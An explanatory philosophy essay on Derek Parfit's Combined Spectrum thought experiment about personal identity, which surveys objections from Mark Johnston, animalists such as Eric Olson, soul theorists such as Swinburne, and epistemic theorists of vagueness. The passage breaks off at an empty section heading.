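# Mark Johnston and Other Critics of Parfit's Combined Spectrum Argument

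## What the Combined Spectrum is and what Parfit draws from it

The Combined Spectrum is a thought experiment about personal identity, which the British philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It is a range of imaginary operations in which surgeons replace different proportions of Parfit's cells with cells like those of the film star Greta Garbo. The more cells they replace, the less the person who wakes up resembles Parfit, and the more that person resembles Garbo, in both mind and body. Parfit argued that for operations in the middle of the range, it is neither true nor false that the person who wakes up would be him. He also held, mostly on other grounds, that identity is not what gives people reason to care about their own futures.

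### Identity, reductionism and Relation R

Parfit's question is about numerical identity. Two white billiard balls can be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two balls. If we paint one of them red, it no longer looks as it did yesterday, but it is still numerically the same ball. Similarly, a man may expect marriage to make him a different person in character and still expect to be numerically the same person.

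Parfit's reductionism is the view that a person's continued existence just consists in more particular facts about a body, a brain and a series of connected mental events. Someone could state all those facts without claiming that the person exists. Most people already think this way about nations. France exists, but its existence just consists in its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory.

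Suppose a club meets for several years and then stops. Years later, some of its members start a club with the same name and the same rules. Is it the old club, or a new one exactly like it? If the rules never covered revival and the members themselves would not give an answer, then neither answer is true, even though everyone can know who met, when, and under what rules. Parfit calls such a question empty, because "same club" and "new club" are two descriptions of one course of events.

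Non-reductionists hold that personal identity is something beyond these continuities. In the best-known version, Descartes held that each person is a purely mental thing, a soul or Ego. Other non-reductionists deny that people are separate things of this kind but still think identity is a further fact that does not consist in facts about brains and memories.

Parfit argues that what matters is Relation R, which he defines as psychological connectedness and continuity with the right kind of cause. Connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention, or keeping a belief or trait. Two days in a life may have thousands of these links or only one. Parfit calls connectedness strong if the number of links over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly every actual person. Continuity is an overlapping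 chain of strong connections, so a woman of sixty can be continuous with a girl of six whose life she has almost entirely forgotten.

### Williams's prisoner and the Psychological Spectrum

Parfit developed the Combined Spectrum by reworking a puzzle from Bernard Williams. In *The Self and the Future*, Williams (1970) told one story in two ways. In the first version, two people, A and B, enter a machine, and each body comes out with the other person's memories and character. Beforehand, each must choose on selfish grounds which body will later receive $100,000 and which will be tortured. It seems wise for A to choose the money for B's body, since that body will have A's memories. A and B therefore appear to have swapped bodies.

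In the second telling, a captor tells his prisoner that he will torture him tomorrow. He adds that the prisoner will forget this warning, and then that he will forget everything else. The prisoner will instead have impressions of another living man's past, which the captor will copy from that man's brain. None of this seems to give the prisoner a reason to stop being afraid, since he now seems to face madness as well as torture. But this is one half of the machine story, and this time the person seems to stay with his body.

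One might object that the second telling leaves out B, and that B's old body is where A will really be. So Williams built a bridge of six cases, with torture for A's body at the end of each:

- A suffers total amnesia.
- His character changes as well.
- He acquires invented memories.
- The new memories and traits fit B.
- They come from B's brain, which the process leaves as it was.
- B's brain receives A's memories and traits in return.

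A clearly has reason to fear the pain in the amnesia case, and it is hard to say which addition removes that reason. The last addition does not affect what happens to A's body.

Williams anticipated the reply that some of these cases are borderline, and thought it might satisfy onlookers but would be useless to A. Someone who learns that one person in a group of five will get hurt can be half afraid, because it will turn out either to be him or not to be him. In a borderline case, neither will turn out to be true. If A imagines the pain from the inside, he has already assumed that he will feel it, and if he concludes that he can't imagine it that way, he has decided that he won't. Williams thought it even worse to settle the matter by convention, as lawyers do with disputed property. *The Combined Spectrum* (2023), a Pomona College teaching handout, draws on this to object that if it were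 indeterminate whether I am Q, it would be indeterminate whether I see the white room that Q sees, which makes no sense.

Williams did not reach a firm conclusion. It seemed straightforward to him that a person can fear a future event no matter what psychological changes come before it, and he asked his opponents to show what was wrong with this principle.

Parfit answered by turning the single case into a range. In the Psychological Spectrum, a surgeon has many switches, each of which removes a few of Parfit's memories, installs a few that fit Napoleon's life, and slightly changes his character. The first two switches would leave him more bad-tempered and no longer upset by the sight of people being killed. With all of them on, the person in the chair has no psychological connection with Parfit. He plainly survives the first switch, and it is hard to believe that any one further switch could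 end his existence. So it seems he survives them all, as Williams had concluded.

The reasoning resembles the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, yet a single grain is not a heap. Parfit does not claim to solve that paradox in general. He argues that people readily accept that there is no answer to whether some piles are heaps, or simply choose a minimum number of grains, but do not accept this kind of response when the question is whether they will be alive tomorrow.

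### The Physical Spectrum and the Combined Spectrum

The Physical Spectrum varies how much of Parfit's body is replaced while keeping his psychology the same. Surgeons replace some proportion of his cells with exact duplicates, such as 1, 50 or 99 per cent. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build a replica out of new matter. Each case is a separate operation, done all at once, rather than a stage in a gradual replacement. In every case, the person who wakes up thinks he is Parfit. The verdict most people find least implausible is that he survives in all of them.

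The Psychological Spectrum therefore suggests that having the same brain is enough for survival whatever happens to the mind, while the Physical Spectrum suggests that having the same psychology is enough whatever happens to the brain. Someone could still accept both conclusions and say that either kind of continuity is enough.

The Combined Spectrum takes away that refuge, because both continuities run out together. Parfit supposes that scientists recorded the state of every cell in Garbo's body when she was thirty, and that surgeons now replace his cells with dissimilar ones that match her record. He describes the cases in words. Percentages make them easier to compare:

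| Cells replaced | Who wakes up | Is it Parfit? |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | A man with all of Parfit's cells and memories | Yes |
| 1% | Nearly the same man, with eyes a little like Garbo's, a few of her memories and a new taste for acting | Yes |
| 50% | Someone with half of Parfit's cells and a mixture of two people's memories and habits | No answer, on Parfit's view |
| 51% | Almost the same mixture, with slightly more of Garbo | No answer, on Parfit's view |
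| 100% | A replica of Garbo, made entirely of new matter | No |

The two people who might wake up after operations 50 and 51 differ by one cell in a hundred and perhaps a handful of memories. If Parfit would survive one operation but not the other, his survival would depend entirely on that small difference. In Parfit's own version, neighbouring operations differ by only a few cells.

### The argument for indeterminacy

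Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. At the near end, where the surgeons do nothing, the person who wakes up is Parfit.
2. At the far end, where they make a replica of Garbo, the person who wakes up is not Parfit.
3. No tiny change between neighbouring cases makes the difference between life and death.
4. So in some of the middle cases it is indeterminate whether the person who wakes up is Parfit, and the question is empty.

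Parfit needs premise 3 only as the claim that a case where he definitely survives is never next to a case where he definitely does not. If the premise meant that anyone who survives one operation would also survive the next, it would imply that Parfit survives even at the Garbo end of the spectrum, which contradicts premise 2. The weaker claim is enough to establish the indeterminacy, because if he either definitely survived or definitely did not in every case, two cases with opposite answers would have to be next to each other somewhere.

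Emptiness is a stronger claim than indeterminacy, and Parfit argues for it by offering a choice. No one can still claim to survive in every case, since the person at the far end has no connection with them. So either there is a sharp borderline somewhere in the range, or reductionism is true and the middle cases are like the revived club.

Anyone who believes in the borderline must accept that a few cells can determine whether someone lives, and that nobody could ever find out which cells. Performing the operations would not reveal them. At some point along the range, the person who wakes up would first deny being Parfit, but her belief cannot settle whether she is Parfit. Parfit finds these two claims together even harder to believe than reductionism.

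Parfit does not think the idea of a borderline was always hopeless. If each person were an indivisible Ego that carried memory and character, surgeons could replace much of a brain without affecting the mind until, at some critical point, the whole psychology vanished. They could then find the borderline by experiment. Parfit describes evidence that might have supported such Egos, such as a Japanese woman correctly saying where a Bronze Age warrior buried a bracelet, along with thousands of similar cases. The actual evidence is against such Egos, because memory and character depend on the brain and damage can weaken them by degrees. The argument relies heavily on this empirical claim.

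Some philosophers want to keep the borderline without believing in the Ego. Parfit asks them what the difference between the two neighbouring cases would consist in, and he thinks they have no answer. Others would simply decide where to draw a line. Parfit doesn't object, because an arbitrary line cannot make one operation as good as survival and the next as bad as death.

This argument compares two things that are hard to believe, and it does not prove its conclusion. It also leaves open the view that people are separately existing things whose identity is sometimes indeterminate. Parfit notices this gap but sets the view aside because he thinks few people would accept it.

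### From reductionism to what matters

Suppose reductionism is true. It does not yet follow that people should stop caring about whether they will be alive. For that, Parfit needs something like this:

5. Personal identity just consists in physical and psychological continuity.
6. If one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter in themselves.
7. So personal identity is not what matters in survival.

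The Combined Spectrum supports step 5. Step 6 is a claim about value, which no number of cases between Parfit and Garbo could establish. *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit's later restatement, separates the two stages, covering the nature of identity in an earlier part and its importance in a later one. A version of step 6, his Argument from Below, appears only in the later part.

*Reasons and Persons* divides the arguments in the same way. The spectra appear in chapter 11, and the main case against the importance of identity appears in chapter 12, where Parfit imagines surgeons transplanting each half of his brain into a different body. That argument has its own premise, that his relation to each of the two resulting people contains everything that matters in ordinary survival. When he reviews the chapters, Parfit draws the claim that identity can be indeterminate from the spectra, and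 the claim that identity is not what matters from the brain division. He calls the second claim more important because it applies to people's actual lives.

The philosopher Anthony Brueckner worried that Parfit used indeterminacy to show that identity is unimportant and then dropped it once he had reached that conclusion. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity*, Parfit (1993) repeated that the argument from division does not need indeterminacy, and that he had used the Combined Spectrum to defend indeterminacy.

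Gustafsson, in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, points out a more direct route from the spectrum to the conclusion. He observes that in the middle cases a patient seems to have what matters to a limited degree, whereas identity is all or nothing, so identity cannot be what matters. This is close to Parfit's thinking, since he too says that the relations that matter come partly in degrees. But it adds a premise about what matters that someone who cares only about being alive tomorrow will not grant.

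### Where the critics aim

Critics of the argument's method challenge the evidence for steps 1 to 3. They doubt that anyone's reactions to impossible surgery show what people are. The Princeton philosopher Mark Johnston is the leading critic of this kind.

Those who think that questions of identity always have a definite answer reject step 3. Some are non-reductionists, such as Richard Swinburne and Geoffrey Madell, who also reject step 5. Others do not rely on a soul, but hold that even vague words have exact boundaries that nobody can know. Williams's difficulty about fear bears on step 4, because it is a reason to doubt that a person could ever judge it indeterminate whether he will survive.

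Animalists, who say that each of us is a human organism, dispute the psychological half of step 5. They think that a change of memory or character does not in itself bring anyone closer to ceasing to exist. The animalist Eric Olson (2015) has also argued against Parfit's later claim that a person is only the thinking part of a human being.

Johnston's other objection is to step 6, and it poses the greatest threat to Parfit's conclusion about what matters. He argues that a person's survival can matter even if the facts that make it up would not matter by themselves.

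## Whether intuitions about imaginary cases show what we are

In *Human Beings* (1987), Mark Johnston argued against relying on imaginary surgery. He criticized what he called the method of cases, in which philosophers collect intuitions about who would survive in real and imaginary situations and then look for the criterion of identity that best fits those intuitions.

### Johnston's attack on the method of cases

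In The Orb's interview *Metaphysical Dangers, and the Danger of Metaphysics*, Johnston explains that people who rely on intuitions about imaginary cases assume that anyone who has mastered a concept knows, at least implicitly, exactly when it applies. If so, a clear reaction to teletransportation, in which a machine destroys someone's body and builds a copy elsewhere, would reveal part of what "same person" means.

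Johnston thinks people rely on rough generalisations like "birds can fly", which are useful even though penguins can't fly. We recognise each other by our bodies, memories and characters, which go together in ordinary life. Our generalisations about persons only had to work in those ordinary cases. Teletransportation separates the body from memory and character, so even a confident reaction to it doesn't tell us much about what we are.

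Irrelevant details can also affect these reactions. Johnston suggests that after a long enough conversation about how similar Hannibal and Eisenhower were, people might agree that Hannibal would have dropped an atomic bomb on Rome. He also cites Williams's story of a prisoner, about which people reach opposite verdicts depending on how it is told. Johnston still trusts some thought experiments, but only those tightly constrained by a causal or explanatory model.

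Johnston also tried to explain where the misleading intuitions come from. According to Robinson's *Human Beings, Human Animals, and Mentalistic Survival*, he thought people tend to picture themselves as a "bare locus" of consciousness, a lasting thing to which experiences appear, distinct from the body and from any particular experience. Johnston thought people make this mistake because they are not aware of the brain processes that produce their experiences, and so assume there aren't any. A bare locus could survive any bodily or mental change, so someone who half believes they are one will find it easy to imagine surviving almost anything. Johnston suspected that even philosophers who reject souls keep some of this picture.

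Johnston compares memory and character to fingerprints. Matching fingerprints are good evidence that we have the same person, but no one thinks a surgeon could move a man into a new body by copying his fingerprints onto it. Johnston finds it just as silly to think a machine could do this by copying the man's memories.

### Human beings and living brains

Johnston set aside the method of cases and asked what sort of thing we could be keeping track of when we easily recognise ourselves and others. The human animal is an obvious candidate, but he thought it was as good as a conceptual truth that "a person cannot be outlived by (what once was) his own mind". He also held that a mind is only a way in which something like a brain functions, not a separate thing. So he concluded that a person survives as long as his living brain does.

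Johnston calls the things that survive in this way human beings. A human being normally consists of a human animal but is not identical to it. Robinson illustrates this relation with a cloak that consists of a piece of cloth and a button. If someone destroys the button, the cloak consists of the cloth alone. But the cloak and the cloth are still two things, because the button was once part of the cloak but never part of the cloth. In the same way, a human being could come to consist of only a brain.

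Johnston and the animalists disagree about what happens to a person whose cerebrum is removed. Suppose surgeons remove a woman's cerebrum, the upper part of the brain that supports thought and memory, and keep it alive and thinking in a vat. Her brain stem stays behind and keeps her heart and lungs going. Olson would say that she is the unconscious animal on the operating table. Johnston should say that she is in the vat. If the surgeons removed her whole brain instead, both would say that she went with it, since Olson has argued that an animal could survive being pared down to its brain. Their reasons would still differ, because Olson cares about the brain's control of the body's life and Johnston cares about its role in thought.

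Robinson thinks Johnston's position is unstable. Johnston moved away from the view that we are animals partly because memory seems well suited to keeping track of minds, but he then replaced the mind with the brain in his account. Robinson imagines doctors curing Alzheimer's by replacing brain tissue with chips, a few cells at a time, and copying the tissue's information onto them. Memory would then be a better guide to which organism someone is than to which brain they have.

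Johnston also considers only things whose survival we can describe without mentioning the mind, which excludes psychological theories from the start. Robinson points out that common sense is not so strict. We can follow a ripple across a pond even though it moves through different water, and a person might be a pattern of mental life that different matter carries at different times. I think this is a good objection, because Johnston needed to argue against that possibility in the paper and did not.

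Robinson also argues that Johnston has to say a person survives total amnesia and a complete change of character, provided the brain keeps working. If so, Johnston's view gives the same verdict as animalism on the Psychological Spectrum, where the same brain continues throughout. But in the Combined Spectrum, the surgeons replace the brain as well. If they swap half its cells for Garbo-like ones in a single operation, it is far from clear whether it is still the same brain, so Johnston's theory has unclear cases too.

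In the interview, he allows that when our rough criteria conflict, there may still be a fact that nobody can discover. His attack therefore blocks the inference from "we can't say whether the person survives" to "there is no answer", but it doesn't provide an answer.

### What the cases can still show

In *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many*, Weaver and Turri cite Kathleen Wilkes and Tamar Gendler, among other philosophers, for wider doubts about science fiction cases. We learn what makes a heart a heart from an anatomy textbook, and what makes a wolf a wolf from a biologist, not from imaginary cases. It isn't obvious why persons should be an exception.

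In *Morals, Metaphysics and The Method of Cases*, Simon Beck defends the use of imaginary cases despite psychological evidence that people often don't know why they react as they do. In one experiment he describes, shoppers comparing identical items of clothing tended to prefer the ones on the right, but nearly all of them denied that position had influenced them. Beck replies that this would matter only if intuitions had to be reliable reports about reality. He thinks they need only show what someone currently thinks a person is, and whether anything in the world fits that idea is a separate question. Johnston could answer that our concept of a person may have no exact conditions for intuitions to reveal. But Beck would also be satisfied with learning which principles matter most when we apply the concept, and some rough generalisations can matter more than others.

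Parfit defends his use of imaginary cases in a similar way. In *A Response*, he conceded to the philosopher Grant Gillett that our concepts may fail to apply once we imagine away the natural facts behind them, but said he was using the cases to investigate people's beliefs. He repeated this in 1995, writing that such cases reveal "not what the truth is, but what we believe". People could have had no firm view about these cases, but most feel sure that the person who wakes up must be either them or someone else. Parfit wanted to expose that conviction so he could argue that it is false. He and Johnston agree more than one might expect, since both think our reactions involve a hidden belief in something like a soul.

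Claims about what most people believe can be tested. Weaver and Turri gave each of 100 US residents one of two stories about a man called Derek who uses a teletransporter on Earth. In one story, a figure steps out on Venus and hugs Derek's wife. In the other, a second figure also steps out on Mars and hugs Derek's mother. Of those who read about two figures, 70% said Derek had hugged both women, and 56% placed him on both planets. Of those who read about one figure, 86% said he had hugged only his wife. A second experiment, with 101 new participants, replaced the teletransporter with surgery that put each half of Derek's brain into a new body, and 73% said he had hugged both women.

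Parfit assumed that people would not say this, because two different people can't both be numerically the same as Derek. Perhaps the participants believe that one person can be in two places, or they may have meant something looser by "Derek". *One but not the same* raises this doubt about other experiments on personal identity. Weaver and Turri's two experiments concern duplication, not the middle of a spectrum, so they don't test the belief that there must always be an answer. But they show that Parfit was guessing when he wrote about what "we" believe. Another study, *Folk concepts of person and identity*, found that ordinary people do not treat psychological continuity as necessary for identity, which suits animalists better than it suits Parfit.

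If the cases show only what people believe, the premises of the spectrum argument need some other support. Step 1 hardly needs any, since the surgeons do nothing. Step 2 is also fairly uncontroversial, because psychological theorists, animalists and Johnston would all deny that Garbo's replica is Parfit.

Johnston could dismiss step 3 if it rested only on a feeling that a few cells couldn't matter so much. But Parfit also challenges his opponents to say what the difference between neighbouring cases would consist in. That challenge is an argument about what exists, although it still assumes that a large difference cannot depend on such a small one.

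Johnston's objection most weakens step 5, which says that identity consists in physical and psychological continuity. Parfit supports the psychological part largely with imaginary cases. In the 1995 paper, he imagines surgeons grafting his head onto his twin brother's body. He rejects the view that a person goes with his body partly because most of us, on reflection, would say that the resulting person was Parfit. He presents this as a claim about the best description of the case, but he is still using an intuition to choose between criteria, which is the use Johnston objects to.

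### The animalist answer

The animalists' main argument is that there is a human animal wherever you are, and it has a working brain, so it seems to think. If you are something else, then two beings are thinking your thoughts. You could never tell which of them you were, because the animal would have the same evidence and reach the same conclusion. The simplest solution is that you are the animal.

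If this is right, Parfit's survival depends on how much of the living animal the surgeons leave in place, which the Physical Spectrum already varied. It makes no difference that the new cells give him Garbo's memories and her taste for acting. An animalist can also deny that Parfit survives at the far end of the Physical Spectrum, since a body that surgeons build from new matter is a new animal, even if it thinks like the old one.

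But the argument for indeterminacy works just as well for animals. If a vet replaced 1% of a dog's cells with duplicates, the same dog would wake up. If the vet destroyed the dog and built a copy, the copy would be a different dog. Between these cases, either a few cells determine whether the dog survives, or there is a range of cases where it is neither true nor false that it does. Parfit similarly says that in the middle of the Physical Spectrum, whether we still have the same human body is merely a verbal question.

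He considers how biology might help. If we saw something strange happening to an unknown animal, we might not know whether it was growing or reproducing, and scientists could find out by learning how that species develops. No such discovery would help with the spectra, because the changes in them are artificial.

An animalist might reply that some cells matter more than others, since on Olson's view the brain stem matters far more to an animal's survival than a leg does. This changes the operations in which survival is unclear, but some unclear cases remain, because the surgeons could also replace any proportion of the brain stem. Olson (2015), in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*, remarks that material things are bound to have fuzzy edges, though he is talking about which molecules belong to a thing, not when it stops existing. Still, someone who accepts blurred boundaries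 in space needs a special reason to insist on sharp ones in time. Unless animalists can give such a reason, they disagree with Parfit about what we are, but not about the indeterminacy.

Brain transplants are a harder case for animalism. If surgeons move Anna's cerebrum into Beth's empty skull, the person who wakes up will remember Anna's life, and most people think she will be Anna. Animalists have to say that she is Beth and mistakenly believes she is Anna.

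A cerebrum alone in a vat is an even harder case for animalists. If it can think, it seems to be a person, but it doesn't seem to be an animal. If this person existed before the operation, there were already two people in one body. If not, the surgeons created a person just by cutting away the tissue around her. Olson (2016) admits that this problem is serious and has no really satisfying solution, though he argues that it is equally bad for animalism's main rival.

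In *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, Hermida (2023) argues that once we describe these operations with accurate neuroscience, none of them separates the person from the animal. Hermida suggests that the surviving animal must also be at least minimally sentient. This requirement wouldn't affect the Combined Spectrum, because the patient wakes up in every case.

### Parfit's thinking part and Olson's objections

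Parfit claimed in a 2012 lecture that each of us is the thinking part of a human animal. An animal sneezes by having a nose that sneezes, and Parfit held that it thinks in the same derivative way, by having a part that thinks. Strictly speaking, that part is the only thinker. On this view, if surgeons move Anna's cerebrum, they move Anna, and if they keep it in a vat, she is in the vat.

Olson agrees that solving all these problems together would be a great merit. But he asks why the thinker should be the brain rather than the head or the whole animal. Parfit seems to need the principle that a true thinker contains only the parts directly involved in its thinking. By the same reasoning, an animal must have a part that does its walking, and it is hard to say whether that part would include the toenails. Different neurons are involved in imagining faces and in remembering names, so on this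 principle one being would do the imagining and another the remembering. Nothing could do both, so there would be no people in the ordinary sense.

Olson's other main objection concerns brains that aren't thinking. A brain exists before birth, when it can't yet support any thought, and someone could preserve it in a jar of formaldehyde after death. If we are brains, we could be in that jar with no psychology at all. Parfit could say that we are "functioning brains", which share the brain's matter but stop existing when it stops working. Olson sees no more reason to believe in these than in "waking brains", which would vanish whenever we fell asleep. If we allowed all such things, each head would contain an enormous number of thinkers, which is much worse than the two we started with. Olson suggests that Parfit could instead accept that we are ordinary brains and add that this doesn't matter,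 since Parfit thinks identity is unimportant.

Olson also found a contradiction in the criterion of identity that Parfit gave in the lecture. According to the criterion, a future person is definitely me if he alone is psychologically continuous with me, because he has enough of my brain. He is definitely not me if he is neither uniquely continuous with me nor has enough of my brain. In all other cases, there is no answer to whether he is me. If surgeons transplant each half of my brain into a different head, but erase one half, the person with the intact half is me, so the person with the erased half is definitely not me. Yet he has enough of my brain, so the criterion also implies that there is no answer to whether he is me.

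One of several repairs Olson considers avoids the contradiction by allowing indeterminacy only when two people both qualify, or perhaps when the continuities hold to an intermediate degree. Parfit would then have to stop treating some cases as unanswerable, including teletransportation, where the copy would definitely not be the original person. He could still treat the middle of the Combined Spectrum as unanswerable, where both continuities hold only in part.

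## Whether personal identity must always have a definite answer

Some philosophers accept the borderline that Parfit found hard to believe in. Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher of religion, holds that a person continues to exist as long as the same soul does. If Parfit's soul would still be there after operation 50 but not after operation 51, he would survive only operation 50, even though the surgeons replace just a few more cells in operation 51.

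As Pollock (2020) points out in a doctoral thesis, appealing to a soul deals with both of Parfit's complaints about a borderline. Nobody can observe a soul, so we should expect the borderline to be impossible to find. And the neighbouring cases on either side of it differ in whether the soul is present.

A borderline does not require anything immaterial. Zimmerman (2020) reports in *Robinson’s Regress Argument from Vagueness to Dualism* that the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm took fairly seriously the idea that a person might be a tiny particle in the brain. Parfit would then survive until the surgeons replaced the cell that contained him. But Zimmerman thinks we have good reason to doubt that there are such particles, because the brain contains the same few kinds of particle as everything around it and has no central place for one of them to occupy.

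Parfit also thought the evidence was against souls, partly because memory and character depend on the brain and partly because of split-brain cases. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) discusses patients after surgeons had disconnected their brain hemispheres. One patient held a pipe, out of sight, in the left hand and tried to write down what it was. The hand slowly wrote P and I. The hemisphere that had not felt the pipe then guessed from those letters and finished the word as "pencil". The hemisphere that had felt it regained control, crossed out the wrong letters and drew a pipe.

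Such patients have two streams of experience, each without awareness of the other. Saying that a single soul has all of a patient's experiences doesn't explain why they fall into two streams. Someone could reply that one soul can have two streams at once, but then the soul is not what unifies a stream of consciousness, and explaining that unity was one of the main reasons for believing in souls.

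### Surviving as Garbo

A believer in souls can also avoid positing a borderline. If Parfit's soul could stay through a complete change of body and character, he might survive every operation. The woman at the far end would then be him, although she would remember only Garbo's life. This contradicts premise 2 of Parfit's argument, that the person at the far end is someone else.

Swinburne has a thought experiment that seems to support this. Surgeons replace a tenth of a man's brain each year until none of the original is left after ten years, but he has remained conscious. Swinburne concludes that people could continue to exist without any continuity of brain, memory or character. Geoffrey Madell went at least as far. Hummel's *Against the Complex versus Simple Distinction* (2016) quotes him as saying that the experiences in the different lives one person could have had belong "unanalysably,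 to the one mind". Madell thought they could do so without any objective connection between them.

Swinburne's case is weaker evidence than it looks. Each year the man keeps nine-tenths of the brain he had the year before, so a reductionist can agree that he survives through a chain of continuity. But in the last operation of the Combined Spectrum, the surgeons destroy everything at once, which leaves no such chain.

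If a soul can lose every memory and trait and still be the same soul, it would also be hard to know that you had kept the same soul since yesterday. If souls don't carry memory or character, a new soul could replace yours while you slept, and the person who woke up would remember your life and notice nothing.

### A further fact without a soul

Other non-reductionists don't posit souls and instead treat a person's survival as a basic fact. Schwenkler defends a similar view in *No Work for a Theory of Personal Identity*. He suggests that philosophers can't analyse the concept of a person's continued existence, and offers this view as an alternative to both dualism and its rivals.

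Parfit called it indefensible to believe in a borderline between surviving and not surviving without also believing in souls, because without souls nothing could make it true that he would survive one operation but not the next. Pollock replies that this begs the question, because someone who thinks survival is basic already denies that anything makes it true.

The same reply applies to Parfit's complaint that a few cells can't make the difference between life and death. On this view, the cells only happen to be what the surgeons change at the point where the person stops existing, and they don't make that difference.

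The philosopher Roy Sorensen raised a different objection to Parfit's complaint, that a tiny change can have a huge result. A raindrop might slow a rocket just enough to stop it from escaping the Earth's gravity. But the raindrop causes the crash, whereas Parfit was asking what survival consists in. As Pollock says, a reductionist can accept that small causes have large effects and still doubt that two almost identical sets of facts could amount to life in one case and death in the other.

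Pollock rejects the further fact for two other reasons. One is that reductionists can do without it. Both sides agree about the cells and the memories, and non-reductionists add a separate fact about survival.

The other reason is that we might never know whether anyone survives. If survival doesn't consist in bodily and psychological continuity, someone could have all of that continuity and still not survive. The philosopher Simon Langford suggests that a law might tie survival to these continuities in our world, though not in every possible world. Pollock replies that a world without the law would look exactly the same to its inhabitants.

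This second objection is less convincing than the first. A world that began five minutes ago, with false memories, would also look the same as ours, but most people don't conclude from this that they know nothing about last year.

The discussion so far has assumed that the further fact would guarantee a definite answer, but it might not. Some philosophers argue that a further fact must either hold or not hold, because it is a single fact and not a collection of smaller ones. Pollock disagrees, arguing that if it can be a basic fact that Parfit survives, or a basic fact that he doesn't, it could also be a basic fact that it is neither true nor false that he does. Johnston, by contrast, allowed only for an answer that nobody can discover.

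Souls might have blurred boundaries too. Hummel reports that Swinburne explains sameness of soul partly by the continuity of immaterial stuff, and that this continuity doesn't require all the stuff to stay the same. We could then imagine someone replacing 1 per cent of Parfit's soul, or 50 per cent, or all of it, and the original puzzle would arise again.

In *Experiences, Subjects, and Conceptual Schemes* (1999), Parfit says that our identity could be determinate in every case only if it involved something "ultimate and simple", meaning something without parts. He admits in a note that this is an oversimplification, because there might be complex things whose identity is always determinate. He thinks he can safely ignore this possibility, but he doesn't explain why.

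### The argument from future pain

Many people who don't believe in souls still feel that there has to be an answer. Suppose Parfit is about to have operation 50 and knows that the person who wakes up will be in pain. He could reason like this:

1. The person who wakes up will be in pain.
2. Either I shall feel that pain or I shall not.
3. If I feel it, that person is me, and if I don't, that person is someone else.
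4. So that person is either me or someone else, and there is an answer.

Swinburne thought a reductionist would have to say that the pain would be partly his. Parfit agreed that this makes no sense, and said he had never meant it. He argued instead that "I shall feel it" and "someone else will feel it" are "merely two descriptions of the same course of events", not two different things that might happen, so once he knows which cells the surgeons will replace, there is nothing more for him to know.

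The reply allows premise 2 to be true in one sense. The revived club is again an example. Whatever exact meaning we give the phrase "same club", it will be true that this either is the old club or isn't. But it is the old club on some of those meanings and not on others, so neither "this is the old club" nor "this isn't the old club" is true on all of them. Parfit could say the same about feeling the pain. Premise 2 would then be true, but it wouldn't follow that there is an answer.

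It is harder to accept that a question is merely verbal when it is about pain than when it is about clubs. Parfit held that whether a creature is in pain is never a merely verbal question. If so, it is hard to see how it could be a verbal question whether *he* will be in pain.

Parfit's two claims are consistent if we separate the pain from the question of whose it is. The 1999 paper compares this to the Queen's horse winning the Derby. If you had bought the horse just before the race, it would have run the same way, but the victory would have been yours. Similarly, he thinks we could settle everything about an experience itself without settling who has it.

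The pain in this case hurts the person who wakes up. This answers the objection that a pain has to hurt someone, while an owner can be miles away from the racecourse. Nobody doubts that the person who wakes up exists and is suffering. The only doubt is whether this person is also the one who went to sleep. I think this answers the argument as stated, because premise 1 concerns the suffering of the person who wakes up, and Parfit doesn't say that anything about that suffering is indeterminate.

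Parfit also tried to show that we could describe the situation without asking whose pain it is. He imagined beings who are like us but have no concept of a person. Where we would say "I am angry", they would say "Anger has arisen here." Before an operation, they would ask whether this brain will continue and whether this sequence of experiences will. If surgeons were going to replace half the brain, these beings wouldn't be puzzled that these questions had no definite answer. Parfit thought their way of thinking would describe reality no worse than ours, and in one respect better, because they would be less likely to assume that there must always be an answer.

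John McDowell objected that such beings would be badly wrong about what experiences are, because experiences are episodes in someone's life. Parfit replied that they would have no false beliefs about this and would just lack some true ones, like people who have the concept of flowing water but not of a river.

But the comparison with rivers won't persuade someone who believes in a further fact. That person will say these beings have overlooked the most important question about the operation. Parfit has described a way of thinking in which the question doesn't come up, but he hasn't shown that it has no answer.

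Parfit also withdrew a stronger claim from *Reasons and Persons*, that we could describe reality completely without saying that people exist. The philosopher Quassim Cassam had pointed out that we can't fully describe the content of people's thoughts about themselves without mentioning those people. Parfit accepted this but didn't think it damaged reductionism. To describe the thought "That is my audio system", we also have to mention the audio system, and nobody concludes from this that the system is more than its parts.

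Parfit also says in the same paper that our conscious lives "start gradually, like the dawn", which fits less easily with his claim about pain. If so, there may be a time early in life when it is unclear whether there is any experience, and therefore whether there is any pain. This doesn't affect the Combined Spectrum, because the patient is fully awake in every case.

### Vague words with exact boundaries

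According to the epistemic theory of vagueness, which Sorensen and Timothy Williamson defend, words like "heap" have exact boundaries that nobody knows. Perhaps 312 grains in a certain arrangement make a heap and 311 do not. If the theory is true, "same person" has an exact boundary too. Parfit might, for example, survive operation 37 but not operation 38.

This borderline can exist without a soul. The two operations differ by a few cells, and those cells matter only because of how people happen to use the phrase "same person". If people had used it slightly differently, the line might have fallen after operation 36.

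Parfit offered a choice between a sharp borderline and reductionism, but someone who accepts the epistemic theory can accept both. They would reject Parfit's conclusion that in the middle cases it is neither true nor false that the patient survives. They could still agree that survival consists in physical and psychological continuity, and that finding the borderline would teach us about the phrase "same person" and nothing more about what happens to the patient.

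An obvious difficulty for the theory is that nobody has explained how our loose use of a word could fix such an exact boundary. As Pollock notes, Williamson replies that nobody has fully explained how use fixes meaning on any other theory either. Swinburne rejects the epistemic theory for ordinary words. He thinks reddish-orange things really are borderline cases of red, so he needs something special about persons, such as a soul, to give them a sharp boundary.

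There are two other main theories of vagueness. On one, vagueness is in language, because "heap" could mean many exact things and we have never chosen between them. On the other, it is in the world, because heaps themselves have fuzzy edges.

Pollock thinks reductionists don't have to choose between the three theories, and borrows an example from the philosopher Ted Sider to explain why. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, is a bachelor if "bachelor" means an unmarried man, but not if it means an unmarried man who is available for marriage. Neither meaning describes the world better. The Combined Spectrum would likewise contain many sharp lines, one for each way of making "same person" exact, but none of them would mark a deep difference between life and death.

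### Whether every question about survival is empty

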